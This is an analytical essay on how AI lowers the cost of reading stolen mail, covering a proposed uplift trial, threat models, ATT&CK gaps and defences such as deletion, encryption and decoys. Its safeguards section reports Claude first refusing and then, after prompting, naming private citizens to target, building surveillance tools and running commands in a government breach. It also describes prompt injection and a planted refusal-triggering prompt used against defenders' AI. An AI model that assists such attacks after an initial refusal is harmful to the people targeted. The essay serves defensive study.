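*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that assessing a risk means identifying a danger and estimating how often it will occur and how much harm it will do. Test scores identify the danger and provide part of the evidence about its frequency, but a high score doesn't mean that attackers will use the tested skill or do much harm with it.

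Lukošiūtė and Swanda asked three models from 2024 or earlier 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask a chatbot, worded to sound innocent. The models agreed to answer 90 to 99% of the time and gave correct answers 33 to 55% of the time. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate because the chatbots helped people use known techniques a little faster, but didn't let them attack many more victims or turn complete novices into hackers.

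The FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. One possible reason is that the effort of writing emails never limited how much phishing attackers did. The effort of reading stolen mail may likewise not be what limits some attackers.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to adopt AI when it cuts costs, lets them work on a larger scale, is easy to use and helps them avoid detection. Using AI to analyse stolen data does well on all four, so by their reasoning it deserves testing at least as much as phishing. They mention the NCSC's warning that AI could find high-value files, but their own questions cover techniques, such as searching a Linux machine for stored keys, not what the collected data means.

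They recommend that testers compare AI with what attackers can already do and include economic measures. They also consider the objection that nobody can predict which skills will become dangerous, so researchers should test widely to get early warning. They reply that researchers still have to set priorities. The objection is a reason to add tests of how well AI analyzes stolen data, since nearly all current tests that provide early warning cover break-ins.

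### Newer tests and a hard search through logs

The newer tests mostly aim to simulate break-ins more realistically. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* replaces isolated tasks with scenarios in which one step depends on another, because models have begun to reach the top scores on older tests. Sperisen and colleagues want testers to add defenders who detect and respond to attacks. These changes would make scores more useful but still wouldn't show what an attacker learns from stolen data.

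Anthropic's tests of linking accounts and locating people come closer, but they did not measure uplift either. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026), a test built for defenders, models receive raw Windows event logs from 106 attack procedures and must report the exact times of malicious events without hints. This closely resembles triage of stolen files, because both involve finding a few important entries among many routine ones.

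Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports on a very similar test by the security company Simbian. To pass, a model had to find more than half of the malicious events for every type of attacker tactic, and none of 11 leading models did. This suggests that searching raw records for rare items can still separate good models from better ones, which CTF puzzles hardly do any more. It doesn't show that the models would do badly on a mailbox, because event logs are very different from emails.

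### A test that starts after the theft

Testers could evaluate the analysis stage by giving every participant the same stolen archive and seeing what they learn from it. Suppose the testers create 100,000 messages for Norvane, the invented shipbuilder, and plant 40 that bear on its lowest price for the ferries. Participants must find the lowest price Norvane would accept and say whether its board has approved it.

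The planted messages should vary in difficulty. One might state a figure without using the word "price". Several might show, only when read together, that the figure fell over a month. Another might show that the board overruled an earlier figure. The testers should also add decoys, such as the lowest price for a different ship. They should include a second question that the archive can't answer, to see who invents an answer.

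Each participant has two hours to set up the search and eight hours to check messages. At a legal reviewer's speed of 50 messages an hour, a participant can check 400, or 0.4% of the archive. Without this limit, a model could get credit for flagging 10,000 messages, far more than a participant would have time to check.

The testers randomly assign participants to two groups. One group has keyword search and the older software that learns from a reader's decisions, and the other has the same tools plus an AI agent. Giving the first group poor tools would exaggerate the uplift. The testers should test both experienced analysts and novices and report their results separately. They should also run the agent alone to see how much human checking adds.

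The number of participants depends on how much they differ from one another. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference d between two groups, when individual results have a standard deviation of σ, a common rule of thumb is

n = 16 × (σ / d)²

participants in each group. If recall varies by 20 percentage points between people and the testers want to detect a difference of 15 points, they need about 28 people in each group. A smaller trial could easily miss an uplift that matters.

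### Scoring an invented trial

Say that 30 people take part in each group and get these average results, with wages of $40 an hour and Claude Fable 5.2 reading the whole archive for each person in the AI group:

| Measure | Search tools only | Search tools and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Messages reported as relevant | 20 | 36 |
| Correctly reported | 14 | 30 |
| Recall (out of 40) | 35% | 75% |
| Precision | 70% | 83% |
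| Hours of human work | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of wages and AI | $400 | $960 |
| People who answered the requirement correctly | 6 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

AI more than doubles recall but raises the cost of each correct message from $29 to $32. The increase might deter a criminal who could make the same profit from any 14 messages, but a spy service that needs all the relevant messages would pay it. If Claude Haiku 5.5 performed equally well, reading the archive would cost about $7 and each correct message less than $14.

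The final row is the most important because the minister asked for an answer, not a set of messages. With AI, the share of correct answers rises from 20% to 50%. With only 60 participants, the 95% confidence interval for this 30-point increase is about 7 to 53 points, so the trial shows that AI helps but not by how much. Half the people with AI still get the answer wrong, perhaps because they find the finance director's figure but miss or misread the board's decision.

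To measure the labour saved, the testers could let some people without AI keep working until they also reach 75% recall. If that takes 60 hours, AI makes this part of the work six times faster. Amdahl's formula gives the effect on an entire operation, which becomes 1.1 times faster if analysis takes 11% of the labour and 5.2 times faster if it takes 97%. Testers could use the same method to measure the hours AI saves in breaking in, which would put the two kinds of help in the same unit.

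The wages and the AI would cost about $41,000, not counting the extra hours or the work of building the archive. Anthropic spent roughly half that on the search that found the old OpenBSD flaw, so cost is a weak reason not to run such a trial.

### Ordinary skills, artificial mail and advice to attackers

Some would object that the test measures ordinary document work, since a lawyer searching a client's email needs the same skill as a spy searching a victim's. If a developer withheld every model that scored well, businesses would lose the models they buy to read documents, while attackers could turn to open-weight models. Exploit writing is different because relatively few customers need it, so a developer can restrict it without making the model useless to everyone else.

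This is a good argument against using the score to decide whether to release a model, but a weaker one against measuring the skill. The results would show whether a new model adds much to what the best open-weight model already offers, which kinds of attacker gain most from it, and when a cheap model becomes good enough to make small firms' mail worth stealing. Developers need that information to decide which kinds of misuse to look for, even if they never set a threshold.

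Synthetic archives may also be too easy, as Anthropic's simulated posts may have been. If a model wrote the planted messages, their artificial style could help the AI group more than the group using search tools, and the trial would then overstate the uplift.

Testers could reduce this bias by having people write the planted messages and hiding them in real business mail, used with the owners' consent and with names changed. The Enron emails would be a poor choice because models may have seen them in training. Real mail may also contain relevant messages that nobody planted, so an expert would have to check each reported message before the testers marked it wrong. The testers could also repeat the trial on a legal archive for which experts have already judged a large sample of documents. If AI gave a similar advantage on the legal archive and the synthetic one, the synthetic one would probably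 be realistic enough.

Publishing the results could also help attackers. Criminals could use a ranking of the cheapest models for finding secrets in stolen mail, or the instructions that worked best. Lukošiūtė and Swanda released their questions because the misuse they covered was already widely documented. Much the same is true of document search, since companies that sell e-discovery software advertise how well it works, and attackers have been giving stolen data to AI since at least 2025.

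The testers could still publish the size of the uplift while keeping the archive, the instructions and the ranking of cheap models private. Rodriguez and colleagues used unpublished puzzles so that models could not have learned the answers in training. A private archive would protect the test in the same way, though outside researchers would need some controlled access to check the results.

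## Threat models and safeguards when the harm comes after the theft

A threat model is a list of who might attack an organisation, how they would do it and what they would gain. A threat model based on the kill chain ends when the thief has copied the data, so it leaves out what the thief learns from it. When reading stolen data was expensive, a company could reasonably hope that nobody would notice one damaging message among hundreds of thousands. Now that a model can read a whole archive cheaply, it is safer to assume that a thief will read everything.

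### A propeller maker's mail, before and after

Halsvik, another invented firm, has 150 employees and makes propellers for the shipbuilder Norvane. Its archive holds 400,000 messages from the past ten years. In one of them, an engineer warns that a batch of propeller shafts failed a stress test, and a manager replies that the firm has already shipped them. Other messages contain Norvane's draft budget for the ferries.

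| | Before cheap reading | After |
|---|---|---|
| Likely attackers | Ransomware gangs, invoice fraudsters | The same, plus extortionists who read the mail and spies interested in Norvane |
| Messages they read | A few thousand, found by keyword | All 400,000 |
| Cost of reading everything | $200,000–320,000 | $28–2,240 |
| Chance of finding the shaft email (invented) | 20% | 75% |
| What they gain | A ransom for locked files | Also payment for silence about the shafts, and Norvane's budget |
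| When the danger ends | When Halsvik restores its files | When the secrets stop mattering |

If t is the chance of a theft in a given year, f the chance that the thief finds the shaft email, and L the harm that follows, the email's expected cost to Halsvik each year is

t × f × L

With t at 2%, f at 20% and L at $500,000, the expected cost is $2,000 a year. Full reading raises f to 75%. It may also raise t, since some thieves will now find Halsvik worth robbing. If t doubles to 4%, the expected cost rises to $15,000 a year, 7.5 times the original figure.

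In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic argued in general terms that t will rise because AI cuts attackers' costs and leaves their potential payoffs largely unchanged, making "previously marginal targets viable". Firms like Halsvik can also lose their data without being individually targeted. A suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into one software provider and took data from thousands of its customers. Anthropic did not report what the thieves learned about each customer, so the case is evidence that attackers steal data in bulk, but not that they read all of it.

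Assuming that thieves read everything can overstate the danger. A gang with the mail of thousands of firms still needs people to negotiate with each victim, and most victims may never hear from it. But Halsvik can't count on being among them, and spies have a different reason to be interested in it, which is its connection to Norvane. The Russian group GTG-20006 stole mail from makers of drone components, which are connected to drone manufacturers in roughly the same way.

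Old thefts also need re-examining. Suppose someone copied 150,000 of Halsvik's messages in 2021, and the firm closed the case after changing its passwords. The prices in those messages are now out of date, but the faulty shafts may still be in use on a ferry. For about $840, Halsvik could have Claude Fable 5.2 read its own copy of the messages to find out what is still dangerous.

Criminals keep old data and reuse it. Anthropic found that suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stored stolen databases for later use and sale. One French-speaking member combined data from several French breaches into a searchable service. The data included about 400,000 records from a telecoms company, with customers' bank account numbers. Building this service, like building the "fafsearch" search engine, mostly took database work, so the case shows that old breaches have value but not that language models created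 that value.

### Where the attack catalogues stop

Firewalls, intrusion alarms and antivirus programs all depend on activity on the victim's systems. Once stolen email is on the attacker's own machine, the victim can't log or block what the attacker does with it.

MITRE's ATT&CK database has the same limit. It lists 15 tactics, which are goals an attacker may have during an intrusion. The last two are exfiltration and impact (manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems and data). No tactic covers working out what stolen data means.

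ATT&CK does record analysis that takes place inside the victim's network, but under other headings. MITRE's entry for the GTG-1002 campaign, in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude, mentions "data analysis" in its summary, but its table has no technique for analysis. The table lists Claude's search for sensitive files under file discovery, its processing of large volumes of data under automated collection, and its report on the results under exfiltration. Someone who built a threat model from that table would plan for attackers copying data but overlook their use of AI to analyze it.

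MITRE has not strictly excluded activity that defenders can't see, although doing so would be defensible in a catalogue written for them. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) describes a technique, added in March, in which attackers use AI to collect and analyse public information about a target, including material they could use for extortion. MITRE concedes that much of this happens out of the target's sight and that preventive controls can't easily stop it. An entry for the analysis of stolen data would have the same weakness but could still be useful, because it would remind firms to plan for attackers analysing what they steal and give investigators a place to record it.

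Guru and colleagues, who matched banned Claude accounts to ATT&CK, reported in June that Anthropic was in "active conversations with MITRE" about how ATT&CK could cover new AI-enabled behaviour. They wanted it to include AI that links the stages of an attack, decides where to go next and acts without a person. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes the talks in similar terms. Neither account mentions adding the reading of stolen data.

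MITRE released a new version of ATT&CK on 13 October. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), it includes new AI-related techniques and an entry on the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, but still has 15 tactics. Rees's study guide, *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, marks two kinds of prompt injection among the additions. Prompt injection means putting instructions into text that an AI will read, so that it does something its owner did not want. These techniques target the victim's AI, which is a real problem but a separate one from attackers using their own AI to read stolen data.

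### Refusals, bans and requests that look like office work

Attackers run some of their analysis of stolen data on AI developers' machines, where the developers can see it and the victims can't. Recognising it is harder, because summarising a mailbox, putting names in a table and translating a contract are ordinary office tasks, and the request may contain no sign that the documents are stolen.

Anthropic's September 2026 report has the fullest public record of what a model refused and what it did for the same users:

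| User | What Claude refused | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese police academy student | A weekly report on suppressing unrest | After further prompting, gave guidance that named ten private citizens to target |
| Operator seeking recruits among Uyghurs' contacts in Syria | Covert interrogation, fake personas on a large scale | Profiled people and wrote recruitment messages |
| Two Iranian security units | Explicit profiling and propaganda | Built many of their surveillance tools |
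| Iranian malware developer | Nine of ten openly malicious requests | Helped build software for spying on individuals |

Claude was fairly good at refusing requests that stated a harmful purpose, but much worse at refusing the paperwork and programming that served that purpose. In a case related to the student's, it complied across many sessions without any intervention. The Mexican breach was similar. According to a news report that Schneier quotes in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Claude first warned the user about malicious intent, then complied and ran thousands of commands.

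This record makes the safeguards look weaker than they are, because Anthropic chose notable cases of misuse, which would not include a thief who gave up after one refusal. The record also covers only the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic's most capable models now have safeguards that block prohibited requests as they arrive, such as those for ransomware development and mass exfiltration. Both examples come before the analysis stage, and someone who uploads an already stolen mailbox no longer needs to exfiltrate anything.

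Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to these operations, and in the ShinyHunters cases it also contacted the authorities and the victims. A developer that notices someone analysing stolen files may therefore be able to alert a company that has missed the theft.

Banned users have ways to keep using AI. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate ran attacks for about three weeks using an AI key stolen from a victim. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Axios that some users moved to open-source models when safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble. A Chinese military researcher was already running a private model alongside Claude, and Mali's locally run surveillance platform kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant who built it.

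A user banned from Claude can switch to the best model they can run themselves, so the effect of a ban depends on how much worse that model is. For linking accounts, the difference is small, since the open-weight Kimi K3 matched the leading models on all but the hard tasks. It is larger for a lone criminal whose computer can run only a small model, because small models produce many more false alarms, which the criminal has to check. Bans and refusals are therefore likely to slow down individuals more than states. The developer also can't see what users do once they move to a private model, which is an argument for investigating suspicious accounts before closing them, as long as nobody is in immediate danger.

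### Lawful readers of other people's mail

Journalists, lawyers and fraud investigators also read other people's documents in bulk. The Panama Papers, which journalists began reporting on in 2016, were 11.5 million files leaked from a law firm that set up offshore companies. At a legal reviewer's pace of 50 documents an hour, one person would need about 115 working years to read them. A model can barely distinguish a reporter searching those files for a minister's name from a blackmailer doing the same.

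Thieves are probably rare among the people who upload large archives, so blocking suspicious accounts could harm many lawful customers. Suppose 100,000 customers upload such archives in a year and 100 of them are thieves. A detector that caught 90% of the thieves and wrongly flagged 2% of everyone else would flag 90 thieves and 1,998 lawful customers, or about 22 lawful customers for each thief. If the developer blocked them all, the thieves could switch to open-weight models, while a law firm might miss a court deadline. Having staff investigate each flagged account first would avoid most of the wrongful blocks, but the staff would see lawyers' confidential files and the names of journalists' sources.

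Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is a partial solution for security work, since it lets defenders continue with tasks that attackers also perform. A developer could offer something similar to newsrooms and law firms, whose identities are easy to check. It would work less well for freelance reporters, and exiles investigating their own government may have good reasons not to prove who they are. Verified accounts would also be worth stealing, for the same reason that AI keys are.

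A more promising approach is to look at what the user wants to do with the results. A lawyer has no reason to ask how much the owner of a mailbox would pay to keep it private, and few reporters need a list of dissidents whose relatives the police could threaten. Safeguards aimed at ransom demands and at leverage over named people would not affect most lawful work, but they would miss many spies. The service that stole Norvane's mail wants to know the lowest price in it, and a lawyer in a contract dispute could ask the same question.

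### Deleting mail

Developers can stop only some uses of AI to analyze stolen data, so organizations have to limit what intruders can find to read. The simplest way is to delete more data. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management said that anyone it had investigated since 2000 was highly likely to be among the victims of its breach. The breach would have exposed fewer people if the agency had removed older files from its connected systems.

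How much deletion helps depends on how quickly the material ages. If a message loses half its value to a thief every h years and mail arrives at a steady rate, then keeping messages for T years instead of A years leaves this share of the archive's value:

(1 − 2^(−T/h)) / (1 − 2^(−A/h))

Here is what Halsvik would gain by keeping its mail for two years instead of ten, with invented values of h:

| Material | Value halves every | Value removed |
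|---|---|---|
| Prices and bids | 6 months | 6% |
| Contracts and plans | 2 years | 48% |
| Personal details | 10 years | 74% |

Deleting data would do almost nothing to protect the next bid, but it would do a lot to protect former employees. The deletion has to be permanent, however, because attackers may also look for deleted messages. The Iranian malware developer designed tools to download mailboxes along with their deleted messages, though Anthropic saw him only build and test the tools, not use them on victims.

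Firms also have to keep some records by law, and old mail can have legitimate uses. If Halsvik deleted the engineer's warning after two years, a blackmailer could not find it, but neither could investigators looking into a ferry accident.

### Encrypting each message

Halsvik could instead encrypt each message with its own key and have a separate server issue keys as staff open their mail. A thief who copied only the mail server would get text that no model could summarise. A thief who took over an administrator's account could still request keys, but the key server could limit how many it issues each day. At 500 messages a day, opening all 400,000 would take 800 days, however much the thief spent on AI.

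A limit of 500 decryption keys a day is less useful against a thief who can see subject lines and uses the keys on the most promising messages. Staff also could not easily search old mail, and any search program or AI assistant with permission to decrypt everything would be an obvious target for theft.

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the participants' devices can read them. GTG-20006 got around this by linking its own devices to victims' accounts, and stole their conversations. Encryption protects a copied archive much better than it protects an account whose owner has given an intruder access.

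### Planting false documents

False documents make it harder for the thief to check results. If Norvane's archive has four messages that state its real lowest price and the firm plants twelve that state other figures, a reader who has no other way to tell them apart has a one in four chance of picking a true one. Emmanuel Macron's campaign tried this in the 2017 French presidential election. Its digital director, Mounir Mahjoubi, told the *New York Times* that the campaign had filled false accounts with false documents so that hackers would have to spend time verifying them. He thought this had slowed the hackers but not stopped them, and they did publish the campaign's mail.

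A model might reduce even that delay by checking whether anyone replied to a message, whether the figure agrees with a spreadsheet and whether the sender was on holiday that day. Convincing decoys would need whole false conversations, which AI could also write. But these decoys could also deceive Norvane's own staff, auditors and AI assistants. If the firm marks the decoys so that its people can ignore them, a thief may find the mark.

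Decoy passwords have a better chance of working, because a thief checks a password by trying it. If Halsvik leaves a few passwords in its mail that don't belong to any real employee, any attempt to use one is a nearly certain sign that someone has been reading the mail. This gives the victim some of the visibility it otherwise lacks after the theft, but the decoys won't detect a spy who only wants to read about prices.

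A firm could also plant text meant to confuse the thief's AI. *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that one group of hackers put a prompt about a nuclear weapon in a malicious script to interfere with the AI tools defenders use to examine code, presumably by making them refuse to go on. Attackers evidently consider the trick worth trying, which is weak evidence that it works. In a mail archive, it would probably work best against hosted models with strict safeguards and worst against an open-weight model altered to refuse nothing. It could also stop Halsvik's own lawyers from using AI on the same mail.

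### Reading the archive before the thief does

Victims usually still have the data the thief copied, and they can use the same models to read it. European data protection law generally requires a company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach of personal data. Halsvik would need 111 people working without a break to read 400,000 messages in that time. With AI, it could list the exposed passwords, bank details and sensitive conversations on the first day.

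The firm could then act on the list by changing the passwords, warning Norvane that its budget has been stolen, and recalling the shafts. Once the firm has told its customers about the fault, a blackmailer has little left to threaten it with.

The evidence that such a review would work is indirect but fairly good. In the Redgrave test, an AI tool found more of the relevant legal documents than a team using older software, with far less human work. Halsvik also knows its business better than a thief does, so it can ask better questions. But it has less time. Some of the break-ins that Anthropic described went from first access to bulk theft within hours, and a firm that discovers a theft months later is probably too late to find the important material before the thief does. It may also lack the logs to tell which messages the thief took.

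A firm's review of its own data is most valuable before any theft. The password search that Carlini and colleagues ran on the Enron emails cost little, and a firm can run the same search on its own mail and change every password it finds. It should then destroy the list of results, because the list would save a thief most of the work.

### Encrypted hoards

Thieves and intelligence services also keep encrypted data that they can't yet read, in the hope that someone will break the encryption later. That hope became more reasonable in 2026, when discoveries by AI companies prompted the NSA's December warning about encryption.

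If the chance that someone breaks the encryption is c in any given year, the chance that it happens within s years is

1 − (1 − c)^s

At 5% a year, a bid that has to stay secret for three weeks faces a risk of only 0.3%, while a medical record that has to stay secret for 20 years faces a risk of 64%. If AI's discoveries raised c to 15%, the risk to the medical record would be 96% and the risk to the bid would still be under 1%. Outsiders don't know how far c has risen, and it must differ between kinds of encryption. Even so, organisations whose secrets last for decades have the most reason to worry.

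Each encryption key may remain expensive to break. If breaking one costs $1,000 and a single key protects Halsvik's whole archive, a thief can open all of it for $1,000. If each message has its own key, opening everything would cost $400 million. Separate keys lose this advantage if one master key protects them all, which is a common design. Better triage also makes a weakness in encryption more useful to a thief. Encrypted mail often leaves the sender, recipient and date visible, so a thief could use them to choose the 50 messages most likely to be valuable and decrypt only those for $50,000.

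The victim can do little about data that has already been stolen. Stronger encryption protects only against future thefts, and deleting the originals leaves the thief's copy intact. European law nevertheless excuses a firm from telling the people affected if encryption has made the stolen data unintelligible. This exemption makes more sense for passwords, which the firm can change the same day, than for medical histories, which patients will still need kept secret if someone breaks the encryption ten years later.
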